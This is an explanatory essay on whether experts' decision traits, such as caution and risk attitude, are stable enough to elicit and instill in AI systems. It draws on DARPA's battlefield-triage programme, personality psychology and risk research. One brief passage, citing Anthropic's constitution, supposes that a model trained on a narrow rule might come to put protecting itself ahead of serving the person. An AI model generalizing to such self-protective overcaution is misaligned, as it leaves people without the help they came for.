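# Are decision traits stable enough to elicit from experts and instill in AI systems?

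## What is a decision trait, and what would it take to pass one from an expert to an AI system?

A decision trait is a lasting tendency to decide in a certain way, and it varies from person to person. Examples include patience, deference to rules, and attitude to risk, which has been studied extensively. Psychologists measure such traits to explain why two people act differently in the same circumstances, and economists use them to predict how people save, invest or insure themselves. Some AI researchers have found another use for them. If an expert's good judgment rests partly on traits, it might be possible to measure those traits and build them into an AI system, which would then decide somewhat like the expert.

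The idea has been tested most explicitly in military medicine. DARPA (2022), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme called In the Moment for situations in which two experienced leaders may choose differently and often no single choice is right. It proposed to capture the key characteristics of expert decision-making and represent them in algorithms. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, names battlefield triage as the application, where a medic without enough help or supplies must decide whom to treat first. DARPA (2025) explicitly set aside competence at a task to focus on difficult decisions on which experts disagree. An engineer can teach the system the right answer when every competent medic would do the same thing, but when medics would differ, the engineer can only copy how a medic decides.

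### Traits, states and rules

Suppose a surgeon postpones an operation. She may be a cautious person who postpones in most doubtful cases. She may have slept badly and feel uneasy today. Or she may be following a hospital rule that forbids surgery below a certain blood count. These explanations lead to different predictions about her next patient. Caution, if it is a trait, will show again next month and in other kinds of cases. Unease is a state and will pass. The rule applies only when the blood count is too low, and a bold colleague who has learned it will postpone too.

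In psychology, a trait is a characteristic pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that is consistent over time and across relevant situations, and a state has the same content but lasts a shorter time, according to *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*. In the studies it reviews, differences between people account for only 18 to 33 percent of the variation in momentary personality states, and the rest is variation within the same person. *New Approaches to Characterize Psychological Traits and States*, a thesis that applied statistical models to repeated self-reports from the COVID-19 pandemic, describes psychological measures as mixtures of trait-like and state-like parts. A caution score measured in a single afternoon therefore partly reflects the person's state at the time.

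People can have a trait without behaving identically everywhere. *How Similar Are Students’ Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* recounts the psychologist Seymour Epstein's position that stability across situations demonstrates a trait, and that broad dispositions can exist even though situations also influence behaviour. For example, nearly everyone drives more slowly on ice, but the cautious drivers may still be the slowest.

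Traits and rules are harder to separate in an AI system than in a surgeon. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character that the AI developer Anthropic intends for its Claude models. It grants that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but generally favors judgment because rules fail in cases nobody foresaw. It also describes how a rule could turn into a trait. A model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that does not serve the person, might come to see itself as the sort of entity that puts protecting itself first. The document presents this as a risk and cites no experiment, but the possibility matters to anyone who hopes to instill only one narrow habit.

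### Attitude to risk in one gamble

A coin toss that pays 20 for heads and 0 for tails pays 10 on average. Almost anyone would take a sure 19 instead of the toss but turn down a sure 1. Somewhere in between is the amount a person values exactly as much as the toss, which economists call the certainty equivalent. Risk attitude is the size and direction of the gap between that amount and the average payoff. Someone whose certainty equivalent is 10 is indifferent to risk. Someone who would settle for 7 gives up 3 of expected gain to avoid the uncertainty, while someone who holds out for 12 is in effect paying 2 to keep it.

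The standard economic account derives the gap from a utility function, a curve that shows how much each amount of money is worth to a person. A person is cautious when the curve flattens, so that the second 10 adds less than the first. Suppose the curve is the square root. The utility of 20 is then 4.47 and the utility of 0 is 0, so the toss has an expected utility of half of 4.47, or 2.24. A sure 5 has the same utility, because the square root of 5 is 2.24. This person would trade the toss for any sure amount above 5, which is half the toss's average payout of 10.

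Bending the curve more or less represents other degrees of caution. If utility is u(x) = x^(1−r), with r below 1, the certainty equivalent of the toss is 20 × 0.5^(1/(1−r)). When r is 0, the curve is a straight line and the certainty equivalent is 10. It falls to 8.4 when r is 0.2, and to 5 when r is 0.5, which is the square root again. A negative r bends the curve upward, and at −1 the certainty equivalent is 14.1. A single number can therefore describe a person's whole attitude to risk, which is a large part of its appeal to engineers.

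But the number depends on what the curve is applied to. If the same square-root curve applies to the person's total wealth, and she already has 1,000, her certainty equivalent for the toss rises to about 9.98 and her caution nearly disappears. A curve over wealth that is bent enough to explain why people refuse small gambles implies that they would be absurdly cautious about large ones. *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics* (O'Donoghue and Somerville, 2018) credits the expected-utility model with many important insights, but also reports that economists and psychologists have found various problems with it as a description of how people choose. Anyone who copies r into an AI system and then changes the stakes is therefore relying on the model as well as on the expert.

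The term "risk preference" is ambiguous. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018) explain in *Risk Preference* that psychologists usually use it to mean a propensity for rewarding activities that carry some potential for loss, such as drug use. Economists more often use it to mean a taste for higher variance in returns, whether gains or losses. A surgeon could therefore score high on one and low on the other without being inconsistent.

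### What makes a measure good

An elicitation method is any procedure for measuring a trait, such as a questionnaire, a series of lottery choices or an analysis of past decisions. It can go wrong in several ways, each with its own term.

Reliability is the share of the variance in people's scores that is not random error, from 0 to 1. If a caution test has a reliability of 0.8 among surgeons, a fifth of the variance in their scores is random error. The usual check is the test-retest correlation, which is the correlation between people's scores on the same test taken at two different times. *What Correlations Mean for Individual People* (Mõttus, 2022) puts it close to 0.9 for well-established psychological tests taken two weeks apart. When the tests are several years apart, the correlation reflects both measurement error and real change in the people.

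A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. A lottery task meant to measure caution might rank people the same way every time but mostly measure their skill at arithmetic. Convergent validity is how closely different measures of the same supposed trait agree. For example, two questionnaires on neuroticism, the tendency to worry and have low moods, correlate at about 0.7 on average. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts behaviour outside the test. Conscientiousness scores, for instance, correlate at about 0.25 with job performance. Cross-situational consistency is how far people keep the same ranking on a trait from one situation to another. It is high if the medics who ration blood most strictly in a field hospital are also the strictest in a city emergency room.

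A trait has rank-order stability if people keep their positions relative to one another over time, and absolute stability if each person keeps the same level. Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) points out in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* that psychologists who call a trait stable mean rank-order stability. *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?* followed medical students for six years. Their agreeableness scores at the start and the end correlated at 0.50, so the order partly held, but the average rose by 0.72 standard deviations, a large shift. Mata and colleagues give intelligence as the extreme case, in which people keep their rank for decades even though a lack of sleep lowers performance and reasoning declines in old age.

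That definition is not enough for an AI system, because the system needs a level at which to act rather than a rank among surgeons. If every surgeon grows more cautious by the same amount after the measurement, rank-order stability is perfect, but every copied score is out of date.

### What a correlation means for one expert

Most evidence on traits consists of correlations across many people, but a proposal to copy an expert concerns one person. Mõttus translates correlations into terms that apply to individuals by dividing people into equal thirds on each of two measures and checking where those in the top third on the first measure fall on the second.

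| Correlation | Top third again | Middle third | Bottom third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 39–44% | 33% | 24–27% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 25% | 3% |

The row for 0.2 gives the range of figures for correlations between 0.15 and 0.25, where most correlations in psychology fall. At that strength, a high scorer is more likely to drop than to score high again. At a correlation of 0.5, the odds of scoring high again are slightly better than even. At 0.8 they are good, though more than a quarter of high scorers still move down. Middle scorers are less likely to stay in their group, with only 38 percent doing so at 0.5 and 50 percent at 0.8. This is a problem if the expert worth copying is moderately cautious.

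If scores are bell-shaped and measured in standard deviations from the average, the best forecast of a person's second score is her first score multiplied by the correlation between the two. An expert who is two standard deviations more cautious than her average peer should score 0.4 above average on a second measure if the correlation is 0.2, 1.0 if it is 0.5, and 1.6 if it is 0.8. Using her first score unchanged would overshoot in all three cases. Compared with guessing the average, the forecast reduces the typical error by 2, 13 and 40 percent respectively.

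Measures of risk attitude cover much of this range. Mata and colleagues estimate that the test-retest correlation after five years is about 0.2 for lottery choices and 0.5 for self-reports. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which has data on 358 measures, also found behavioural tasks less stable than self-reports.

### Four links from expert to machine

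Passing on a trait means measuring it in the expert, recording the result in a form a system can use, building it into the system, and expecting the behaviour to appear in new situations. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) carried out all four steps as part of In the Moment, and their paper, *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, shows what each step requires.

An expert's traits must be measured reliably. Participants filled in psychological questionnaires and answered "probes", short triage scenarios with a hard choice. One attribute was the priority a medic gives to saving the most lives, even if that means treating several moderately injured patients before one who is close to death. Preliminary analysis suggested that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario. The team used far fewer, about 12 per attribute in one study. They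 fitted a smooth probability curve to the answers, but this added no information about the medic.

The recorded score must describe the person and not the test, so convergent validity matters. The record may be a trait profile, which lists a target score for each trait, or a regularizing prior, a default toward which the system is pulled with a set strength while it learns or decides. Cohn and colleagues found single target numbers too crude because the scores for how well a system matched its target bunched between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for systems designed to match it ideally. They switched to a probability distribution for each attribute, which also records how much a person varies.

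Building the trait in requires that the system acquire it to the right degree, and in its decisions as well as in its descriptions of itself. The programme tried two designs. One was a language model that prompts and selected cases steered toward a high or a low level of each attribute. The other retrieved and adapted earlier triage decisions filed under a decision-maker's profile. Another approach pushes a language model's internal activations along a trait direction, a direction that corresponds to the trait. ("Trait vector" can mean either a profile or a direction.)

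The last step, from the test scenarios to new situations, requires both the expert's tendency and the system's to extend beyond those scenarios. If a medic is cautious only when patients are dying, a system that faithfully copies her score will also be cautious about ordering bandages. Cohn and colleagues adopt the expert's consistency as a principle, describing the attributes as "stable, psychologically grounded traits". On their account, a medic who first treats the patients most likely to survive, then turns to the critical ones once enough lives are safe, has kept the same trait and expressed it differently. That is plausible, but it makes the principle hard to refute unless researchers state beforehand which changes of behaviour the trait predicts.

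Their experiments tested whether people trust a decision-maker who resembles them. In a study of 32 medics, physicians, nurses and paramedics, similarity did not significantly predict trust. In a later study, similarity in the priority placed on saving the most lives predicted trust, but similarity in the priority placed on patients' later quality of life did not. After the team rescored the data with a new method, both predicted trust. These results about trust are encouraging, but they don't show whether a profile from one set of cases predicts what the same medic would do in a different setting.

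Losses at each step also compound. If many experts each had a system built to copy them, and each of the four steps preserved the differences between experts with a correlation of 0.8 and unrelated errors, the end-to-end correlation would be 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 0.41. At roughly that correlation, by Mõttus's estimate, only half of those who score high on one measure also score high on the other.

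### Copying, averaging and asking

How much of this matters depends on what a developer wants from the experts. Copying one expert is the most demanding option, because that person's level of the trait must stay stable over time and across cases, and there are no other experts to compensate for her lapses.

Individual experts' answers need not be as stable if a panel's answers are averaged, because random errors partly cancel. With 25 experts, the typical error of the average is a fifth of one expert's. Members can even change rank within the panel from month to month, as long as the group's mean stays the same. But drift that members share does not cancel, so the average for a panel of those medical students would have shifted too. The average may also be a value that no member holds. If half the panel values the coin toss at 4 and the other half at 12, the mean is 8.

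A developer can instead ask experts which traits a system ought to have. A bold surgeon may well want a careful machine, so her own behaviour need not be consistent. Her recommendation does need to be stable. She should give much the same answer next month and when the question is worded differently, and other experts should have reasons to accept it. Askell and colleagues work this way when they state the character Claude should have without measuring anyone's habits. Somebody still has to turn the words into behaviour that lasts. Projects that copy people cannot wholly avoid asking which traits a system ought to have either. Cohn and colleagues chose their initial attributes in consultation with a retired military surgeon. Three years after announcing the programme, DARPA still listed what to align to among the things it needed to understand.

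## Do people behave consistently from one situation to another?

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists disagreed about how far traits carry over from one situation to another, a dispute that became known as the person-situation debate. Some expected a child who is honest in an exam to be honest on the playground as well. Others thought conduct depends mainly on circumstances, so that behaviour in exams is a poor guide to behaviour on the playground. The debate matters for copying experts because any test of an expert covers only a few situations, and a system that learns from the test will operate in others.

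### The low correlations

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May carried out the first famous study of this question at Teachers College, Columbia University, and published results in 1928. They gave schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in several settings and compared how the same children behaved in each. Their Character Education Inquiry ran for five years, and Maller ranks it among the most extensive research on measuring character in *General and Specific Factors in Character*. Time magazine reported on an early series of May's tests on 245 pupils at a public school in Manhattan. Three percent of the children cheated while teachers watched closely. When teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, the cheaters began passing notes.

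Children who all cheat more in an unwatched room may still be consistent, because they may keep the same rank relative to one another. Psychologists therefore correlated people's behaviour in one situation with their behaviour in another. The correlations were typically above zero but low. They disappointed researchers from Hartshorne and May onward, as the psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda recount in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995).

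Theodore Newcomb got a similar result in 1929. He studied how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp, using daily records of behavior such as how much of the time a boy talked at meals or played alone. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) reports that the average correlation between situations was about 0.14. If scores follow a bell curve, the more outgoing of two boys in one situation would also be the more outgoing in another about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

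Mischel reviewed this literature in *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the book that set off the debate. According to Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), the studies Mischel reviewed, including Hartshorne and May's, consistently produced correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. At 0.3, behaviour in one situation accounts for 9 percent of the variance in another, and whichever of two people ranks higher in the first situation also ranks higher in the second 60 percent of the time. In Fleeson's example, the most talkative people at a party are not likely to be the most talkative in a seminar. Many psychologists took Mischel's book as an attack on their whole field, but he held that people did behave in consistent ways and that researchers had been looking for the consistency in the wrong place.

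### Averages and single acts

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single acts are a poor test of a trait. A shy person may speak up once because a friend is in the room, and a bold one may stay silent because of a headache. Over many occasions, such accidents tend to cancel out. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, explains that a person's average shyness is therefore easier to predict than her shyness at any particular moment.

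The Spearman-Brown formula, known to psychologists since the early twentieth century, gives the amount by which averaging over acts raises the correlation. Suppose that any two acts correlate at r across people, and treat each act as the sum of the person's constant tendency and a chance component specific to that act. If each act's score has a variance of 1, the tendency contributes r and the chance component contributes 1 − r. Averaging k acts leaves the tendency unchanged but divides the chance variance by k, so the average has a variance of r + (1 − r)/k. Two such averages over different acts share only the tendency, so their correlation is r divided by that variance, which simplifies to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

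When single acts correlate at 0.2, averages over 10 acts correlate at 10 × 0.2 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 0.71. Newcomb's data on boys at camp cover 21 situations with an average correlation of 0.14, so by the same formula a boy's average across them should correlate at 0.77 with his average across 21 other situations of the same sort. The same data can therefore look like evidence for or against traits, depending on whether one wants to predict an average or a single act.

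Averaging a person's past acts loses most of its benefit when the aim is to predict their next act, because chance influences on that act can't be averaged out. If any two single acts correlate at r, the average of k acts correlates with one new act at r / √(r + (1 − r)/k), which never exceeds √r. When r is 0.2, the limit is about 0.45.

| Past acts in the average | Correlation with another average of the same size | Correlation with one new act |
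|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

A hundred past decisions would therefore measure a medic's average caution very precisely. But they would reduce the typical error in forecasting her next decision by only about 10 percent, compared with guessing the average for all medics. Knowing her average may be good enough for planning a year's blood supply, but it doesn't help much in predicting how she will treat a particular patient.

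Mischel and Philip Peake answered Epstein in 1982 with a study of 63 students at Carleton College. Undergraduates first told the researchers which behaviours counted as conscientious there and where to look for them. The researchers then observed the 63 students repeatedly over a semester in classrooms, dormitories, the library and other places. Students behaved much the same way from one occasion to the next when the type of situation was the same. Their behaviour varied a great deal between different types of situation, and a student could be more conscientious than most in one type and less conscientious than most in another.

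Mischel concluded that behaviour is substantially stable over time but only slightly consistent across situations, and that people believe in broad traits because they notice the stability over time. In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, Diener and Larsen (1984) thought his conclusion about situations was premature because too few studies had examined consistency across them, especially in natural settings.

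Averaging many acts from one kind of situation improves predictions about that kind much more than predictions about others. Suppose that 20 percent of the variance in caution comes from a person's general tendency, 30 percent from how that person reacts to a particular kind of situation, and 50 percent from chance. Two averages of 30 acts each, all from the same kind of situation, would correlate at 0.97. If the second average came from a different kind of situation, the correlation would be only 0.39, and adding more acts could not raise it above 0.40. Only sampling more kinds of situation would help. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile of a medic would take 30 to 50 probes per scenario. Under these assumptions, that many probes would measure her very well in that scenario but leave her conduct elsewhere largely unknown.

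### A wide range around a stable centre

Fleeson tried to settle the debate by recording each person's behaviour at many moments. In studies of this kind, participants carry a handheld device for a few weeks and rate their current behaviour several times a day. They use a scale from 1 to 7 for extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect, which are versions of the Big Five, the broad traits that dominate personality psychology. The ratings show how often each person acted at each level of each trait.

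Fleeson found that a typical person's behaviour varied more from moment to moment than people's averages differed from one another. It varied as much as emotion, which most people think of as a passing state. But people's averages in one week typically correlated at around 0.9 with their averages in another. Averages can be this stable even when single reports correlate weakly. If people file five reports a day and single reports correlate at 0.2, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a correlation of 0.90 between their averages for two different weeks.

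Fleeson concluded that both sides had been right and that personality is best described as a distribution of behaviour. Almost everyone is sometimes outgoing and sometimes withdrawn, but people differ in how outgoing they are on average, and those averages hardly change. People also differ reliably in how much they vary. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* reports that participants' average levels of extraverted experience correlated at 0.95 from one week to the next, and the size of their fluctuations at 0.82. Differences between people accounted for 31 to 55 percent of the variance in daily behaviours in that study, compared with 18 to 33 percent in the studies of momentary states mentioned earlier. How variable people seem therefore depends partly on what researchers measure and in whom.

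The correlation of 0.9 between weekly averages may reflect a stable mixture of situations as well as a stable person, because an ordinary week involves the same job, family and commute as the one before. It does not show that a person's average would stay the same after a move to a new job, or that a surgeon would be as cautious in a field hospital as in their usual workplace.

### If this situation, then that behaviour

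A distribution shows how often a person is cautious or aggressive, but not in which situations. Mischel gives the example of two people who are equally aggressive on average. One bullies people he has power over and is friendly to people who have power over him, while the other does the reverse. Averaging would make them look identical and hide whom each one bullies. Mischel and Shoda proposed that such patterns, which they called behavioural signatures, are part of personality. A signature is a set of if-then statements that link situations to behaviours.

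They had tested the idea with their colleague Jack Wright at a residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Observers followed the children for six weeks, an average of 167 hours per child. They recorded behaviour in five situations: a peer teased or threatened the child, an adult gave a warning, an adult imposed a time-out, a peer made a friendly approach, or an adult gave praise. The researchers chose these from the circumstances that children and staff mentioned when asked to describe others at the camp. Earlier studies had usually defined situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodworking. A reaction to teasing can appear in any setting, whereas a pattern specific to woodworking has little use outside the workshop.

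The researchers first scored each child relative to the average for each situation. If most children become aggressive when a peer teases them, we learn little about any one child from seeing that response. They then divided the observations into two separate samples and checked whether each child's pattern of ups and downs across the five situations was similar in both. If a trait is only a general level of behaviour, any ups and downs that remain after this adjustment are noise, and the two patterns should not correlate.

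They did correlate, on average by 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. One child was far more verbally aggressive than others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly. Another was most aggressive when a peer was friendly and not especially so after a warning. When Mischel and Shoda compared only the three unpleasant situations, the correlations were 0.48 for verbal aggression and 0.45 for compliance, but those for whining and prosocial talk were no longer statistically significant.

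This is good evidence that some of the variation is systematic, but weaker evidence that anyone could write down a reliable signature for a particular person. A correlation of 0.47 leaves a lot of noise, each child's pattern rests on five situations, and the camp was a treatment programme for children with behaviour problems. Mischel himself grants that much of the variation from one situation to another is random.

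To explain the patterns, Mischel and Shoda describe personality as a network of mental states and processes, including interpretations, expectations, emotions, goals and plans. A situation activates some of them, and these activate others. Because people interpret the same event differently, the same stable network can produce very different behaviour as circumstances change. Some psychologists found this model unhelpful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) quotes John Johnson's complaint that it merely relabels the beliefs and desires of common sense. Even if he is right about the theory, that does not undermine the camp results.

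The idea of signatures also helps us interpret what people report about themselves. When Mischel and Shoda reanalysed the Carleton data, they found that students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the rest. But their signatures were more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, compared with almost zero for those who saw themselves as inconsistent. So an expert who says she is consistent may be right, but mean only that she handles each type of case in her own steady way.

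More recent evidence comes mostly from people's reports of their own behaviour. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, published in May 2026, combined a laboratory study of 189 people with a study of 1,596 people in daily life. The laboratory study kept circumstances similar by using six weekly online group discussions, so that differences in how people described the situation came mainly from interpretation. In both studies, people's momentary personality states varied with how they perceived their situation, and the links were small to medium. In daily life, some links grew, shrank or even reversed depending on where people were, whom they were with and what they were doing. These results fit the view that context shapes how traits appear, but participants rated their own states and their behaviour was not observed.

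### Stability over years

The Big Five came partly from ordinary language. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg reasoned that language would have words for the differences between people that matter most in daily life. He had participants rate themselves or others on long lists of adjectives and used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose ratings rise and fall together. "Fearful" and "fretful", for instance, both fell under neuroticism.

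Adults' scores on such traits are quite stable over time. *Beyond stability* (Asendorpf, 1992) cites James Conley's 1984 estimates from 60 longitudinal studies. After removing measurement error, Conley put the correlation from one year to the next at 0.98 for self-rated extraversion and neuroticism, 0.995 for intelligence, and 0.93 for measures of self-opinion such as life satisfaction. If the yearly rate stays constant, a correlation of 0.98 falls to 0.82 after 10 years and 0.45 after 40, while a correlation of 0.93 falls to 0.48 after 10. Actual test scores would correlate less because they contain measurement error. With a reliability of 0.8, the ten-year correlation for extraversion would be 0.65 instead of 0.82.

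Children's rank order is also much less stable than adults', and *How Stable, Really?* summarises the research as showing moderate consistency over long periods, increasing with age. This helps anyone who wants to measure experienced professionals. Risk attitude appears less stable than the Big Five, at least on the measures discussed earlier.

Stability over decades is compatible with the low correlations that Newcomb and Mischel found. To answer a questionnaire item such as "I am easily frightened", people have to average over the situations they remember. Someone can give the same answer for 30 years and still be fearless on a motorcycle but terrified of public speaking.

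### The dispute over virtue

Philosophers took up the argument around 2000 because many ethical theories rely on virtues such as honesty and compassion. Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued that most people lack these virtues, understood as what Doris calls global traits. A person with a global trait shows it reliably, both in repeated situations of the same kind and across very different situations that call for it. A temperate person in this sense eats moderately at home as well as on every restaurant visit, and also drinks moderately. Harman and Doris accepted that people often behave the same way in the same kind of situation, but denied that most people do so across different kinds.

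Doris and Harman argue that if compassion were a common global trait, experiments would show most people helping whenever help is plainly needed. In a 1969 study, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Seventy percent of those who were alone tried to help, compared with 7 percent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. In another study, 63 percent of unhurried passersby helped a man in apparent distress, compared with 10 percent of those in a hurry. In one version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 65 percent of participants, under pressure from an experimenter, gave what they believed were electric shocks up to the maximum of 450 volts. When two experimenters gave contradictory orders, participants stopped almost at once. Doris and Harman were struck most by how small a change in circumstances could produce or prevent the bad behaviour.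 In their best-known example, people who found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger far more often than those who did not, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes problems in replicating the result.

Unlike Newcomb's correlations, these experiments compare groups of different people, so they cannot show whether individuals keep their rank from one situation to another. The 7 percent who helped beside a passive stranger might be the most helpful people in any situation. But that would not support the claim that most people are compassionate, because being compassionate requires helping to a certain degree, not just more than others do.

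The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* rejects the charge, which critics sometimes make, that Doris and Harman deny that traits exist. It points out that all the main parties now see behaviour as a product of both the person and the situation. Doris accepts local traits, such as honesty in one narrow type of situation. The parties still disagree about how broad traits are and what they imply for ethics.

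Some critics of the experiments argue that laboratory emergencies are artificial and that people behave better on the street. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) analysed 219 surveillance videos of public aggression in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and found that at least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of cases. This is reassuring for victims, but it is weaker support for the theory that virtue is widespread, because the videos averaged 16.3 bystanders and 3.8 interveners, so roughly three-quarters of those present did not step in.

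Other defenders of virtue argue that a wise person should behave differently in different circumstances. The hurried passersby had promised to give a talk and may have weighed that duty against stopping. This explains some cases, but some of the passersby never noticed the man, and nobody would cite finding a dime as a reason to help. A more common reply is that virtue is rare, as Aristotle thought, so the failures of ordinary people do not refute it. But a theory that offers practical guidance then has to explain how the few become virtuous and how everyone else can come close. Some philosophers answer that virtue is a skill that takes long practice. But skills tend to be narrow. Experts on baseball trivia, for example, have unusually good memories only for baseball material. It is also unclear what practising at life as a whole would involve.

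The philosopher Jonathan Webber defends the traditional conception of character against Doris. Miller (2023) instead urges Aristotelians to replace their usual categories of character with mixed traits, which affect behaviour in many situations, as virtues do, but combine good and bad dispositions and so are neither virtues nor vices. This would account for much of the experimental evidence. For example, someone may sincerely want to help people in pain but also dread embarrassing herself in front of strangers, which the psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver consider a powerful and underestimated motive. She helps when she is alone but hesitates when others are present and doing nothing. An AI system that copied only how often she helps would miss this pattern, but copying the pattern faithfully would also pass on her fear of embarrassment.

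## Does a person's attitude to risk carry over from one part of life to another?

Economists have usually assumed that a person's attitude to risk carries over from one part of life to another. In their standard models, a single utility function over wealth governs all of a person's choices, from a pension fund to a dental plan. Many psychologists believe instead that a person's decisions in different contexts have little in common. In *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) treat these positions as extremes and expect the truth to lie between them. An engineer relies on the economists' assumption when they measure a surgeon's caution with money gambles and then build the result into a system that schedules operations.

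### The domain-specific view

Psychologists once gave each person a single score for risk-taking. The Choice Dilemma scale of 1964 combined answers to twelve dilemmas from different parts of life. In *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, Weber, Blais and Betz (2002) objected to combining answers about such different situations. Earlier research had found, for instance, that managers seemed to have a different attitude to risk when using their own money than when using the company's.

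Their alternative is a questionnaire called DOSPERT, short for "domain-specific risk-taking". Respondents rate how likely they would be to do various risky things, and they get a separate score for each of five domains: financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social. Weber and colleagues first tried 101 items on 560 students at Ohio State University. The items included co-signing a friend's car loan, driving home after three drinks, bungee jumping and cheating on an exam. The finished version had 40 items. *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations* (Blais and Weber, 2006) shortened it for use with a wider range of ages and cultures. The American students were not consistently cautious or bold across the domains. Women were more cautious than men in every domain except the social one.

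Weber and colleagues did not conclude that people have a different taste for risk in each domain. They split a person's liking for an option into parts:

preference = a × (expected benefit) + b × (perceived risk) + c

The number b is the person's attitude to risk as she perceives it, and it is negative if she dislikes risk. Take a mountaineer for whom a is 1, b is −1 and c is 0. She rates the benefit of a climb at 6 and its risk at 2, so her preference for it is +4. She also rates the benefit of buying shares at 6, but she rates their risk at 8, so her preference for them is −2. She climbs but keeps her savings in the bank. An observer would call her bold in one domain and timid in the other, although b is the same in both. In the DOSPERT data, differences between domains and between the sexes were mostly associated with differences in perceived risk and benefit rather than differences in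 b. Weber and colleagues cite a similar finding that entrepreneurs differ from other managers because they are too optimistic about the risks, not because they like risk more.

If this account is right, copying an expert's choices and copying her attitude would produce different systems. A medic may delay treating a wound because she underestimates how fast it will bleed. A system trained on her choices would inherit the mistake, while a system with her b and better estimates of bleeding would treat the wound sooner. Weber and colleagues point out that the distinction doesn't matter for predicting behaviour in the same domain, but does matter for changing it. However, their regressions do not rule out that people who enjoy climbing call it safe because they do it, in which case perceived risk is partly a result of the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

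The domains also overlap more than the questionnaire's name suggests. Shou and Olney (2020), in *Assessing a domain-specific risk-taking construct*, collected reliability figures from 104 samples with 30,109 people. Average reliability, measured by how well the items within a domain agree, ranged from 0.68 for social risks to 0.80 for recreational ones. Published correlations between domains in individual samples ranged from −0.07 for social and financial risks, which is almost no relationship, to 0.71 for ethical and health risks. Because of random error, two scales with a reliability of 0.75 would correlate at only 0.75 even if they measured exactly the same thing, so ethical and health risk-taking were hardly distinguishable in the sample with the highest figure. Shou and Olney also report that a statistical model with five independent domains fits the answers poorly, which may point to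 an underlying general tendency to take risks.

### One question about risk in general

The best-known case for a general attitude to risk rests on a single survey question. *Individual risk attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009 working paper, published in a journal in 2011) used the 2004 wave of a representative German household survey with 22,019 respondents. The survey asked people whether they were generally fully prepared to take risks or tried to avoid them, on a scale from 0 to 10. The most common answer was 5, and about 7 percent chose 0. Five more questions used the same scale for driving, financial matters, sports and leisure, health, and career.

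Economists tend to distrust such questions because people lose nothing by answering inaccurately. Dohmen and colleagues therefore put the general question to a separate representative sample of 450 people, who also chose between lotteries and sure amounts for real money. Those who called themselves willing to take risks took more risks in the lotteries, even after the researchers controlled for many other characteristics.

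In the large survey, people's answers about different contexts were strongly but not perfectly correlated. Dohmen and colleagues compared how well each question explained whether people held shares, were self-employed, played sports or smoked. Answers to the general question were related to all four, but the question about a specific context best predicted behaviour in that context. For example, willingness to take risks with health was the best predictor of smoking. Part of that advantage may be circular, since smokers who know the dangers can hardly describe themselves as careful about their health. Einav and colleagues add that the general tendency in this study explains little in absolute terms, though it does well compared with other predictors of risk-taking.

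An earlier version of the study, *Individual Risk Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2005), found that a standard lottery question did not predict all the behaviours that the general question predicted. *Measuring time and risk preferences* likewise reports that attitudes estimated from choice tasks were stable over time and matched people's financial decisions, but were largely unrelated to risky decisions in other important parts of life.

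### A general factor and seven narrower ones

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, measured how much of risk-taking is general. They brought 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 to Basel or Berlin for a day and obtained 39 measures from each. Twenty-two came from questionnaires on how people see their own risk-taking, including DOSPERT. Nine came from behavioural tasks, most of them for real money, such as choosing between lotteries. The other eight recorded how often people did risky things such as smoking, gambling or taking drugs.

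The researchers analysed the results with a bifactor model, which divides the differences between people's scores on each measure into three parts. One part comes from a general factor that can affect every measure, another comes from a narrower factor that only a few related measures share, and the rest is specific to the measure or is random error. The model treats the general and narrow factors as uncorrelated, so a narrow factor reflects only what its measures have in common beyond the general factor.

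Suppose a question about off-piste skiing has a correlation, or loading, of 0.6 with the general factor and 0.5 with a recreational factor. Squaring the loadings shows that the general factor accounts for 36 percent of the variance in answers and the recreational factor for 25 percent, which leaves 39 percent that neither explains. If a question about buying shares has a loading of 0.5 on the general factor and also belongs to a financial factor, the two questions have only the general factor in common. Their correlation should then be 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30.

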